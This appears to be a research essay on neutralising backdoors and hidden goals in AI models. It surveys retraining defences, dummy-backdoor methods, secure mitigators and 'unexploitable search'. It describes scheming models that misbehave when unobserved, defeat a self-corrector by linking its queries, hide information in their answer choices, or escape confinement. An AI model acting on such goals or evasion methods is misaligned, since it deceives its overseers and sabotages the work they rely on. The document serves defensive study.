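The paper also describes a variant that learns from feedback. When someone judges an answer unsafe, the sampler stops using the model that gave this answer the highest probability on similar tasks. This could help with harm that people can recognise afterwards, but not with hidden messages or well-concealed security holes, because nobody would know which answers to report.

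## Can retraining remove a backdoor that nobody has found?

Nobody has a security proof for tasks like recognising photographs or writing letters. To clean a neural network built for such a task, engineers usually train it further and then test whether the backdoor still works. The IRS could do the same with its own copy of Eve's model.

To test whether retraining removes an unknown backdoor, researchers plant a backdoor in a model, retrain the model without using the trigger, and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that still produce the attacker's result. A low rate is evidence only about the backdoors they planted, not a proof of security against others.

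The simplest method is fine-tuning, a short round of further training on clean examples. *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) explains why it often fails. Training changes a model's weights in response to its errors. A well-trained backdoored model makes few errors on clean examples, so fine-tuning hardly changes its weights, including those the backdoor depends on.

### Scrambling the labels first

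Zhu and colleagues therefore damage the model before repairing it. Their method, SEAM, trains the model on a few clean examples with random wrong labels until its accuracy collapses, then on clean examples with the right labels. Neural networks easily lose an old skill while learning a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers normally try to prevent. Here the first stage wipes out both the ordinary task and the backdoor, and the second stage contains no triggered examples that could bring the backdoor back.

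One test used a network that classified small photographs with 92% accuracy and had a 99% attack success rate. In ten separate runs, the researchers trained this network for one pass over 1,000 clean images, using more wrong labels in each run. As the number of wrong labels rose, accuracy and attack success rate both fell almost to zero, with the attack success rate falling slightly faster.

The main tests covered four network designs, three image collections and two attacks. One attack poisoned the training data with images that contained reflections. The other attached a small extra network that recognised the trigger. Attack success was above 99% in every case before treatment and between 0% and 3.7% afterwards, while accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. The forgetting stage used 0.1% as much data as the original training, and the recovery stage used 10%. For one design, treatment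 took on average less than 7% of the time needed to train from scratch. Four models without a backdoor lost about one percentage point of accuracy on average, so an IRS could treat every model as a precaution with little loss of accuracy.

SEAM also worked, though less well, on models from a competition run by NIST, where only 0.1% of the training data was available for both stages. The gap between accuracy and attack success was about 90% of the original accuracy, compared with at least 95% in the main tests. Fine-Pruning, an older method that deletes neurons before fine-tuning, reached 63% to 73% on the same models.

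Zhu and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation that approximates the network as a function linear in its weights. Recovery restores the model's answers on inputs that the network represents similarly to the clean examples used for recovery, and triggered inputs should be less similar to those examples than ordinary inputs are. The clean examples therefore have to come from the same distribution as the model's normal inputs. The explanation seems weaker for a trigger that hardly changes how the network represents an input.

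### Clean training on language models

A general-purpose language model has no short list of labels to scramble, and no small dataset could restore everything it learned, so the usual method is to continue training it on good behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a cue, such as a statement that the year was 2024. Standard safety training removed the behaviour from small models but not from the largest ones. The behaviour also persisted more in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. However, these were compared with models that wrote out no reasoning, so reasoning in general may explain the difference.

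Later experiments confirm that clean training is unreliable. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, continued training backdoored models on about 84 million tokens of ordinary web text, which left attack success rates unchanged. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted backdoors that made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests, then fine-tuned it to refuse such requests when no trigger was present. Attack success fell from 84% to 58% for a trigger made of random letters, from 93% to 88% for Shakespearean style, and from 78% to 24% for an unusual sentence structure.

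A defender can't rely on clean data to dilute the poisoned examples either. Bouger and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Alexandra Souly and colleagues that planting a backdoor takes nearly the same number of poisoned examples whatever the model's size. Larger models usually train on more data, so the poisoned share can be tiny.

### Fine-tuning with an added constraint

Several methods strengthen clean fine-tuning with an extra requirement. CROW, proposed by Nay Myat Min and colleagues in 2025, penalises the model if its activations (the numbers passed from layer to layer) point in very different directions in neighbouring layers, including when the method slightly disturbs the input. BEEAR searches for a disturbance inside the network that makes the model begin a harmful answer, then trains the model to answer safely despite it. BD-VAX creates versions of the model with artificial backdoors,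 looks for components that the backdoors change in consistent ways, suppresses those components and then fine-tunes the model.

In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) tested two of these methods and plain fine-tuning on two 4-billion-parameter models. Their own method needs a known trigger, so it doesn't apply to backdoors nobody has found. They planted six backdoors in each model, using two kinds of trigger and three behaviours: insulting the user, refusing ordinary requests, and inserting a secret key into computer code. The table gives averages over the six backdoors, with changes relative to the untreated backdoored model.

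| Model | Treatment | Attack success | Change in capability | Change in rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 99.5% | – | – |
| Gemma-3-4B | Clean fine-tuning | 69.3% | +0.8% | +1.4 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | CROW | 5.0% | −14.8% | +19.8 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | BD-VAX | 37.6% | +1.6% | +6.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 99.1% | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | Clean fine-tuning | 65.4% | +2.0% | −2.4 points |
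| Qwen3-4B | CROW | 63.3% | −4.5% | +3.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B | BD-VAX | 27.8% | +3.9% | +1.4 points |

CROW nearly eliminated the backdoors in Gemma, but the treated model was less capable and much more likely to answer harmful requests. Results also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. The backdoor that made the model refuse ordinary requests kept a success rate near 100% under most treatments.

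Iwahana and colleagues got worse results from CROW on Llama-3.1-8B, where it lowered attack success by only one to eight points. BEEAR reduced the random-letter attack's success rate from 84% to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10, and the Shakespearean trigger still worked 59% of the time.

Careful tuning might improve these figures, since both teams were promoting their own methods and Iwahana and colleagues mostly kept default settings. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, and so can't use it to tune the defense. Results with default settings may therefore be a fairer guide to what the IRS could expect.

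### Planting a second backdoor and training it out

Iwahana and colleagues propose a less direct method. The defender plants a second backdoor, called a dummy, with a trigger they choose, and then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If both backdoors rely on the same mechanism, disabling the dummy may also disable the original.

In the main experiments, the unknown backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. The researchers planted it with 200 poisoned examples alongside 20,000 ordinary ones. To treat the finished model, they

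1. trained it on 200 harmful requests that contained the made-up word "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and on 200 harmful requests without that word, paired with refusals;
2. trained the result on 200 harmful requests that contained "BadMagic", this time paired with refusals.

Neither step used the unknown trigger, and together they took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. Helpfulness in the table is the average score out of 10 that another language model, GPT-4o, gave to answers to a standard set of questions.

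| Model | Unknown trigger | Attack success before | After | Helpfulness before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random letters | 84% | 1% | 5.30 | 5.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Shakespearean style | 93% | 7% | 5.21 | 5.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentence structure | 78% | 2% | 5.04 | 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random letters | 85% | 1% | 5.22 | 5.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Shakespearean style | 88% | 3% | 5.05 | 5.19 |
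| Qwen2.5-7B | Sentence structure | 75% | 1% | 5.16 | 5.34 |
| Mistral-7B | Random letters | 78% | 0% | 4.63 | 4.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Shakespearean style | 87% | 1% | 4.58 | 4.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Sentence structure | 55% | 0% | 4.60 | 4.16 |

These reductions are large, and only Mistral lost much helpfulness, roughly 10% to 13%. Each rate comes from a single run of 99 requests, so 1% means one request, and a measured rate of 0% could reflect a true rate of up to about 3%.

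The researchers also tried a variant for defenders who train the model themselves on data that may be poisoned. The defender mixes the dummy examples into the training data and removes the dummy afterwards. This suppressed three unknown backdoors at once, cutting the attack success rate to 4% or less on each of the three models. On Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, no attack succeeded more than about 3% of the time.

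The measure of success has a weakness: it counts any answer without typical refusal phrases as a successful attack. The second training step teaches refusals, so the model might simply have become more likely to refuse. That can't be the whole explanation, since plain fine-tuning on refusals was much less effective. The method also worked where refusing was not the goal. When the unknown trigger made Llama give wrong answers to mathematical problems, its accuracy on triggered problems rose from 2% to 70.5% after treatment, close to its 72% on ordinary ones. When the trigger made Mistral begin its answers with "You are stupid", attack success fell from at least 96% to at most 3%.

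The Shakespearean results warrant more caution. In another experiment, Llama models whose training had never included Bible style still complied with 82% to 86% of harmful requests written in it. These models all had some other backdoor, which may have spread to unusual phrasing in general. Alternatively, such phrasing may get past refusals even without a backdoor, in which case part of the 93% for Shakespearean style would be an ordinary jailbreak.

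It is also unclear how much the planting step contributes, because Iwahana and colleagues do not report what happens when the defender skips it and only trains the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic".

### Do different backdoors share a mechanism?

To look for a shared mechanism, Iwahana and colleagues run a model on the same request with and without a trigger and subtract one set of activations from the other. If h(x) is the list of activations in some layer for a request x, the effect of trigger t in that layer is

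TAC(t) = the average over requests x of [h(x with trigger t) − h(x)].

Each trigger pushes the model's activations in a particular direction. The researchers compared the directions for pairs of triggers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. From the middle layers onwards, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1 for two triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, and still about 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds.

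Two triggers that lead to similar answers might produce similar activations even if the backdoors don't share a mechanism. The researchers therefore looked at requests where the two triggers gave clearly different answers, and the similarity remained high. They also compared both triggers with a jailbreak that led to nearly the same answers without using a backdoor. The two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak. But the first check used four requests and the second used sixteen. The model had also learned both backdoors in the same training run, which may have encouraged them to share a mechanism.

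A simpler explanation is that the model learns a broader rule than the attacker intended. After training with the random-letter trigger alone, Llama complied with 33% of harmful requests that contained "BadMagic", a word it had not yet seen in training, compared with 5% of requests without any trigger. It may have learned to react to any strange string, in which case training it to ignore one would affect the other. But this doesn't explain why removing the dummy also suppressed the style and sentence-structure backdoors, because Llama models with those backdoors complied with only 9% and 5% of requests containing "BadMagic".

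### Removing one of eight

Bouger and colleagues tested the idea on eight backdoors with more varied behaviours. These made a model switch to French or German, describe something positive or negative, write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", or continue in capitals or in lower case. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. The researchers planted all eight backdoors in Llama and Qwen models, using about 500 poisoned texts for each. Then, for one backdoor at a time, they trained the model on ordinary text in which that backdoor's trigger occasionally appeared, followed by a normal continuation.

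In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost intact. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers did not suppress the French backdoor, so the effect was not just forgetting.

To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how far each removal run changed the activations in every component of the network on inputs with a given trigger. They then added up the differences between two runs:

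CASD = the sum over all components of |change in run 1 − change in run 2|.

Run 2 deliberately removed the backdoor in question, so a small distance means that run 1 changed the network by similar amounts in the same places. In the Llama and Qwen models, smaller distances went with lower attack success, with rank correlations of about 0.88 to 0.95. Attack success stayed high as the distance shrank, then dropped sharply once the distance passed a threshold.

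The correlation is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it looks. The researchers measured the activations at the end of the trigger, just before the model starts its answer. Any training that stops the French answer will probably make those activations resemble those of a model without the French backdoor, regardless of how the training works. The measure also can't be used to check an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires the trigger.

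The test closest to the IRS's situation used the Gaperon models, which are trained on French and English. Their developers had deliberately included two backdoors, one French and one German, in the original pretraining data. Bouger and colleagues added the other six much later. Removing the lower-case backdoor, one of those six, weakened the two older ones, so a defender can weaken a backdoor that was in the model from the start by adding another one later and removing it.

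On standard tests, the removal runs mostly scored within a point of the run without triggers. The planting procedure lowered some models' scores by more. Qwen3-8B scored 74.7 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before planting and 70.0 afterwards. Bouger and colleagues attribute the loss to the additional training on web text rather than to the backdoors, but a defender who used this procedure to plant a dummy backdoor would still see that loss.

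### Where the transfer fails

The two fixed phrases, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE", were the most persistent. Removing any of the other behaviours left their success rates near 100%, although removing the phrases did affect some of those behaviours. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed phrases may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism.

Iwahana and colleagues found a similar gap when the dummy made the model say "You are stupid" and the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests. Removing the dummy reduced the unknown backdoor's success rate from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, but had no effect on Mistral. The defender therefore needs to know roughly what the attacker wants the model to do, but not what triggers it. The IRS could plant one dummy for each kind of wrong verdict in a model that only approves or flags filings, but a model that writes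 letters could misbehave in an unlimited number of ways. A defender could plant several dummies with different behaviours, but this would take more computing and pose a greater risk to the model's usefulness.

The form of the trigger may also matter. All eight of Bouger and colleagues' original triggers look alike, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any three strange words. In another test, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The researchers had chosen a pair that already showed weak transfer, so the test doesn't settle whether the trigger's form matters.

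Both teams point out that an attacker could design a backdoor that affects the activations differently from any likely dummy, but neither tested such an attack. This is a serious gap in a defence against Eve, who may know the whole method in advance under the definition of secure mitigation.

### Suppressed or removed?

A low attack success rate shows that the tested triggers no longer work, but the model may still contain the mechanism they activated. One could test for this by training the treated model on a few triggered examples and checking whether the behaviour returns faster than a model without a backdoor can learn it. Neither Iwahana and colleagues nor Bouger and colleagues report such a test.

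Indirect evidence suggests that some of these treatments mainly suppress the backdoor rather than remove it. Zhu and colleagues compared the layers of a network before and after they scrambled its labels. The layers near the output had changed a great deal and those near the input much less, which is why the network relearned its ordinary task so quickly. If the early layers had learned to recognise the trigger, they may have kept that ability, and the scrambling may have broken only its connection to the network's answer.

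The threshold that Bouger and colleagues found suggests the same thing. If attack success collapses suddenly after a long, gradual change inside the network, a small change in the opposite direction might restore the backdoor in a model that has just crossed the threshold. This is a guess from their curves, since they did not try to reverse the effect.

The difference would not matter much if the treatment had suppressed every trigger and the IRS never trained the model again. It would matter if the IRS updated the model each year, especially with data from Eve.

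The defender also has no good way to tell whether the treatment worked, because they can test only the dummy trigger, and the unknown backdoor can survive even when the dummy stops working. When the two backdoors had different aims, the dummy's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 2% or less on all three models, but the unknown backdoor still worked between 48% and 84% of the time.

### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

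All of the language-model experiments above used poisoned training data to plant the backdoors. If the attacker's rule acts only through the labels, then by Kaneko's theorem of October 2026, a defender can reconstruct the rule with as many labelled examples as the attacker has.

Kaneko also tested more realistic rules. In one experiment, the backdoor activated only if the input contained every string in a secret set of up to ten. The attacker and the defender needed nearly the same number of examples, even as the number of strings grew. In another, Kaneko used published attacks based on sentence structure, writing style and patterns of word choice. The attackers' models separated triggers from other inputs with 79% to 90% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions were right 80% to 88% of the time. Triggers based on sentence structure or writing style are often hard for existing detectors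 to spot, but this doesn't make their rules harder to learn from examples.

The defender still has to get the examples. Kaneko tried to produce them with Piccolo, a program that searches a model for likely triggers, and labelled each candidate input by whether the backdoored model gave the attacker's response. This worked as well as having the true labels for rules with one or two strings. It took about three times as many examples for three to eight strings, and most attempts with ten strings failed within the limit of 10,000. The search also used the attacker's exact response, so the defender had to know what the backdoor does, as with the dummy backdoor. Kaneko regards removal without detection as the natural approach when nobody can get representative examples of triggers.

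Reconstructing the rule does not remove the behaviour. Kim and colleagues tested the obvious next step, training the model on triggered inputs with normal answers. This nearly eliminated the backdoor that made models refuse ordinary requests, but the backdoors that inserted a secret key into code still worked 84% to 92% of the time, possibly because they activated only on coding requests and the training examples were mostly general instructions. If so, a defender who knows the trigger must also train on the kind of task where the backdoor acts.

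The theorem does not apply if Eve wrote a rule directly into the weights or tampered with the random numbers, as in the known cryptographic backdoors. The retraining experiments provide little evidence about such backdoors either. All the attacks described here used poisoned data except the extra network in Zhu and colleagues' image tests, and none has been proven undetectable.

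## Is neutralising a hidden goal without detecting it a coherent safety aim?

Someone planted every backdoor described so far, but a hidden goal may arise without anyone intending it. Researchers worry that ordinary training could produce a model that has its own aim, behaves well during testing and acts on that aim later. They call this deceptive alignment or scheming.

Suppose Eve is honest, but training gives her model the goal of obtaining more computing power. The model labels filings correctly whenever someone might check, but it would approve fraudulent filings from a company that builds data centres once it concluded that nobody would check. Neither Eve nor the IRS knows about this goal. Could the IRS still use the model safely?

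### How far the analogy with backdoors goes

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a deceptive model to a backdoored one, and the intended model, which behaves as well outside training as in it, to a clean one. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues devised their game between an attacker and a defender.) The trigger is any clue that the model has left training, such as a date later than any it has seen. In both cases, the two models give nearly the same answers on typical inputs and very different answers on a few others.

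Training cannot separate the two models for the same reason that an accuracy test cannot. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the same research, Hilton (2024) explains that current methods improve average behaviour on the training distribution but give no good guarantee about the worst case. In the podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (AXRP), Hubinger compares training to a high-stakes niceness test, which some people would pass because they are nice and others because they know what a nice person would answer.

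ARC acknowledges several limits to the analogy. No adversary produces a deceptive model, so the analogy treats the training process as the adversary. An adversary without constraints always wins, but any particular constraint may be unrealistic. The formal game requires the trigger to be chosen at random, whereas a deceptive model would choose when to act by reasoning carefully about its situation.

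At first, ARC's theorem looks encouraging for hidden goals. Under the theorem, a defence exists if the misbehaviour is rare compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, which for a neural network is similar to the number of parameters. More frequent misbehaviour would show up during training, and training would remove it, so only misbehaviour rare enough for the defence to work should survive. For example, a model with a billion parameters that misbehaved on one input in 100 million would do so about ten times in a billion training examples.

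But ARC doubts that this defence would work on a deceptive model. The defence trains new predictors on batches of answers small enough to miss a randomly chosen trigger, and a deceptive model's trigger is not random. Training a new model could also produce the same hidden goal again. Other methods that push a model towards more "normal" solutions may not help, because a main worry is that they favour goal-directed reasoning as a deep and general strategy.

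Nora Belrose raised a further difference in the LessWrong discussion of *Sleeper Agents*, whose models misbehaved when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Belrose objected that the usual arguments for scheming give reason to expect an inner goal that a model pursues in many contexts, whenever it is likely to succeed, rather than a backdoor with a single cue. Hubinger agreed that his models fell short of this, but replied that they followed their goal in unfamiliar contexts too. He added that changes that brought the models closer to real deception, such as larger size and more reasoning, seemed to make the behaviour harder to remove. Belrose answered that developers could easily include false future dates in training, so a real schemer would have to rely on subtler cues.

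Hubinger told AXRP that poisoning and deceptive alignment are "certainly not the same thing". A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went further, writing that the sleeper-agent results look like normal backdoor research. So the retraining experiments are weak evidence about hidden goals, in either direction.

### Three different aims

Someone who wants to make a hidden goal harmless could mean any of three things:

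1. Right answers: the system answers correctly on the inputs that matter, whatever the model wants.
2. Independence: the deployed system behaves in the same way whatever the model wants.
3. Removal: the model no longer has the goal.

None of these guarantees the others. A system could give the right verdict on every data-centre company while the goal still influences the wording of its letters. Another could be independent of the goal but still make the canonical model's mistakes, and a model with no hidden goal can be wrong for ordinary reasons.

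The table applies the guarantees of the defences described earlier to a model with a hidden goal. This is an inference, since researchers stated most of these guarantees for malicious suppliers or poisoned data.

| Defence | Right answers | Independence | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction for an exactly linear or polynomial rule over a finite field | Yes | Yes | No |
| Local mitigator for real numbers | Only where the canonical answer is right | Up to the error bar | No |
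| Global mitigator for tick boxes | Only where the canonical model is right | Yes | Yes, by replacing the model |
| ARC's defence by relearning | If the trigger is random | If the trigger is random | No |
| Randomized smoothing | No | No | No |
| Consensus sampling | No | Partly, by limiting harmful outputs | No |
| Retraining | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

Retraining is the only method that tries to remove a goal from a large neural network while keeping the network, and there is no proof that it works.

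### Why the first two aims make sense

A secure mitigator would return practically the same output whether an accurate model had no hidden goal, a goal of acquiring computing power, or a goal nobody has thought of. The IRS would not need to know which model it had, or even what kinds of goal are possible. Correct answers and independence from the hidden goal are both properties of the system's behaviour, so they make sense even if nobody can say what that goal is.

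Goldwasser and colleagues' definition also avoids ARC's problem of how to constrain the adversary, because it constrains only the model's accuracy. It applies whether a criminal selected the function or training produced it by accident, and the trigger can depend on any amount of reasoning by the model.

One part of the argument for removing backdoors without detecting them does not carry over to hidden goals. Taking the canonical model from an honest training procedure, as proposed, is reassuring if the danger comes from Eve, the adversary, but not if it comes from training itself. In that case, the canonical model could have the same hidden goal as the suspect model, even though it was chosen independently. A mitigator could then meet the definition perfectly and still reproduce the goal.

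To neutralise a hidden goal, the canonical model therefore has to be something too simple to contain one, such as a linear function or a short sum of characters. Consensus sampling has a related weakness, because similar training could give all the models similar goals.

Removal is also a reasonable aim, but it is less clear what would count as success. Hubinger's hypothesis is that his models still followed instructions, one of which was to deceive. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, compared this to an actor improvising a character. Changing the script changes what the actor does, but the actor's motives still differ from the character's. If a developer trained away the deceptive reasoning in such a model, it would be hard to say whether the training had removed the goal or only the performance.

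The goal may also change over time. According to the comment on Redwood Research's blog, once a model consistently pretends, training responds only to whether the goal makes it pretend, so noise could gradually turn the goal into a different one. A developer might eliminate every trace of the original goal and still have a deceptive model. A secure mitigator's guarantee covers every accurate model, so it would still hold after this drift as long as the model stayed accurate.

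### What a model can infer from its queries

A deceptive model has to recognise when to act. If the IRS asks it about a data-centre company's filing, it can tell from the filing itself. A random self-reduction hides the real filing by querying the model only on random ones, so the model could spoil the result only by being wrong so often that the accuracy test would expose it.

This method fails if the model can connect the queries. Suppose the rule is again 7x modulo 101, and the model's hidden goal is to make the corrector get the wrong answer for 20, which should be 39. The corrector draws u = 50 and queries the model on 70, then on 50. The model correctly answers 86 to the first query. If it still has access to that query when it receives the second, it can subtract 50 from 70 to get 20, and then answer 48 instead of 47. The corrector computes 86 − 48 = 38. The model can do this for every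 u, so every vote is for 38.

This would hardly affect the result of an accuracy test, because two successive random inputs differ by exactly 20 only once in 101 times, and almost never if the modulus were a billion. Shuffling the related queries among unrelated ones would not help much either. Among 1,000 random queries with a modulus of a billion, the chance that any pair differs by exactly 20 is about one in a thousand, so the model could still pick out the related pair.

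The proofs exclude such behaviour by treating a model as a fixed function of its current input. To make this true in practice, a user has to start a fresh copy for every query, without stored notes, shared files or earlier conversation. This is easy for a classifier, but it makes an AI agent much less useful, because agents build on what they have already read and done.

The user also has to test the model under the conditions it will run in. If every real query carried a date that no test query had carried, the model could pass the test and then answer every real query wrongly, and no majority vote could correct the errors. The IRS should therefore strip out such context and keep mixing random filings with known labels into the queries. A fresh copy of the model can't distinguish these tests from the mitigator's queries, since both are random filings, so it can't be accurate on one and wrong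 on the other.

Using tests alongside a mitigator helps answer Belrose's point that a hidden goal would not depend on one rare cue. Frequent misbehaviour defeats a mitigator, because the proofs require a low error rate, but the tests quickly reveal it and the IRS can then stop using the model. The mitigator protects against the rare cases that the tests miss.

### When nobody has the right answers

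All the secure mitigators need correct labels, at least for the accuracy check. For many of the tasks where a hidden goal would be most worrying, such as planning research or writing software, nobody has a list of correct answers. Many answers may be equally acceptable, and a model could produce whichever one serves its hidden goal.

*Unexploitable search*, a proposal connected with the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the term "exploitable search problem" for the risk that a model serves a hidden goal through its choice among equally good answers. If a question has 1,024 such answers, the choice can carry ten bits of hidden information, and 100 such questions can carry 1,000 bits. A model could use this freedom to leave messages for later copies of itself or create weaknesses to exploit later. If it picked uniformly at random among the good answers, the choice would carry no information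 and serve no hidden goal. This is a version of the independence aim for tasks without a single right answer.

Making a model choose at random is difficult. Rewarding varied output doesn't work well, because the model can rename the variables in a program and keep the same security hole. A standard technique from theoretical computer science is to accept only answers that pass a random test, and to make the test stricter until the quality of the answers falls. According to the post, nobody can use this technique efficiently when the answers vary in thousands of independent ways.

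The post proposes a game between two models instead:

1. A checking model secretly picks a property that will count as "evil" in this round.
2. An answering model, which doesn't know the property, gives its answer.
3. If the answer lacks the property, the answering model wins.
4. If the answer has the property, the checking model wins, provided it can produce a similarly good answer without the property.

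Suppose there are four equally good answers, and the checking model can label any one of them evil. If the answering model always gave the third answer, the checking model could learn to label that one evil and win every time. By choosing at random, the answering model loses only a quarter of the rounds. With unlimited computing power, the only equilibrium is for it to choose uniformly among all the good answers, and reaching this equilibrium doesn't require anyone to know the real hidden goal.

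The post also assumes that every harmful answer has a harmless one nearby that looks about as good. Under this assumption, at least half of the answers at the equilibrium are harmless. This is useful only where no single failure is catastrophic, which is the setting the post considers. If a hidden plan needed 20 separate answers to be harmful, and each was harmful half the time independently of the others, the plan would succeed about once in a million attempts.

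A commenter, addressed in the reply as Ryan, argued that the game could make matters worse, because the checking model could declare harmless answers "evil" and so push a well-behaved model into giving harmful ones half of the time. The reply was that most properties are unrelated to safety, so a well-behaved model would mostly be pushed to vary its answers in harmless ways, while a scheming model would have to spread its answers over many conflicting hidden aims. The reply conceded that preventing every catastrophic answer would require a very strong assumption, which probably fails for backdoors in code.

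The reply seems right about coordination, but it depends on the checking model having a suitable range of properties to choose from. It is unclear whether the game still works when both models have limited computing power, and the models might collude if they share a goal. The post proposes training a model to write insecure code and then testing whether the game brings the rate of security holes back to normal, but it reports no such experiment.

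### Long sequences of actions and small errors

The definition of secure mitigation concerns a single answer or a single model, but an agent's actions change the situations it meets next. In theory, the guarantees extend to sequences of actions. If each action is within μ of the canonical one in total variation, whatever came before, then a sequence of T actions is within Tμ of the canonical sequence. If μ is one in a hundred million, a sequence of a million actions is within 1%. If μ is 10%, which rounding allowed per answer in the earlier example, the bound is of little use after a few steps.

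A global mitigator does better because it produces a whole new model once. If the suspect model is not used again, everything the new model does stays within the same μ, however long it runs.

The security guarantee covers every input, including strange situations created by the agent's earlier actions, but the accuracy guarantee holds only on average over the original population. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent would take the canonical action, which could be a bad one even though no hidden goal had influenced it. The existing proofs also require inputs from a known, simple distribution, and the history of an agent's work does not come from one.

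The people who check an agent face a similar difficulty. *Unexploitable search* points out that reviewers might recognise any single catastrophic step but miss preparations spread over many steps, especially if nobody sees all of them together. Guaranteeing each step separately is then not enough unless the guarantee also prevents the steps from serving a common purpose.

Small numerical errors can add up in the same way. If the guarantee allows each estimate of underpaid tax to be off by $100, it allows a total shift of $10 billion over 100 million filings. A model's hidden goal might concern the total rather than any one taxpayer. The unbiased mitigator for linear functions prevents a systematic shift. If its errors were typically $100 and independent, they would partly cancel, leaving a total error of around $1 million.

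### Objections

**The model still has the goal and may pursue it elsewhere.** A local mitigator leaves the model running and protects only the answers that pass through the mitigator. If the IRS also lets the model write letters, install software or use the internet directly, the model can pursue the goal in those ways. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter recommended making systems robust to deception because developers may be unable to prevent it. Another was less optimistic about getting useful work out of clearly misaligned models and expected them to escape first.

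The objection shows that mitigation requires confinement. A model has little opportunity to act elsewhere if it receives one filing at a time on an isolated computer and its only output is a verdict sent to the mitigator. The reply is much weaker for a general-purpose agent, which is useful because it can act in many places.

A developer who neutralises a hidden goal without detecting it doesn't learn where it came from, and may train the next model in the same way and produce the same goal again. ARC and Hilton both suggest watching the training process. In their impossibility proof, the attacker relies on a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily recognise the backdoor. In ordinary training nobody is hiding a key, so developers can inspect the training data and the model at every stage, and may be able to see when the misbehaviour first appears.

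Reconstructing the trigger from examples is less promising. Kaneko notes that examples of triggers usually come from deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour or from investigations after an incident. If a hidden goal has never caused misbehaviour, there is no incident to investigate. Kaneko's theorem also covers only rules learned from labels, and nobody labels data with the conditions under which a deceptive model should defect.

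Developers can still investigate a hidden goal after neutralising it. If the model's verdicts with and without the mitigation differed on 3% of filings overall but on 30% of those from data-centre companies, that would be a strong lead.

Direct detection may also work in some cases. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The researchers built them without using the trigger, from pairs of generic exchanges such as the model answering yes or no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. Given one case where a sleeper agent was about to misbehave and one where it wasn't, the best probes ranked the two correctly over 99% of the time. But Hubinger warned on the AXRP podcast that this might not carry over to deception that arises naturally, because his team had put the behaviour into the models artificially.

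Nobody can observe that a hidden goal has been neutralised, because a system that is now safe may look identical to one where the method's assumptions failed. This is a drawback, but observation can mislead too. *Sleeper Agents* reports that adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that provoke bad behaviour, can teach a backdoored model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then misbehaves less often in tests while the backdoor remains, which creates a "false impression of safety".

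A proof is better evidence than such a test, provided its assumptions hold. But for most language tasks, nobody can yet state a suitable assumption about the ground truth, let alone check it. The objection is therefore a good reason not to claim success for today's language models, but it does not make the aim incoherent.

**A secure mitigator removes rare insights along with rare sabotage.** Suppose Eve's model detects a real type of fraud that occurs in 200 of 100 million filings and that the canonical model misses. Another model might wrongly flag 200 honest filings because of a hidden goal. Both models have a low loss, so a secure mitigator has to return practically the same verdicts for both, and the fraud detection is lost along with the sabotage. This follows from the definition of a secure mitigator, so a better algorithm would not avoid it.

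This drawback grows as the suspect model becomes more capable than the canonical one. A similar disagreement arose over *Unexploitable search*. Ryan preferred to penalise a model for departing from how a capable, careful human would continue its work, since highly unusual actions are more likely to be harmful. The reply was that this penalty would limit the model once it surpasses human ability, which is the situation *Unexploitable search* is meant for.

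The IRS can recover some of the loss by treating the raw verdicts as tips. An auditor could examine the 200 filings that only Eve's model flagged and act on those that turn out to be fraudulent. The model would then influence whom the IRS investigates but not what the auditor concludes. This works wherever someone can check an unusual answer without trusting the model, as with a mathematical proof. If nobody can check the answer, the IRS has to give up the rare insight or accept the risk of sabotage.
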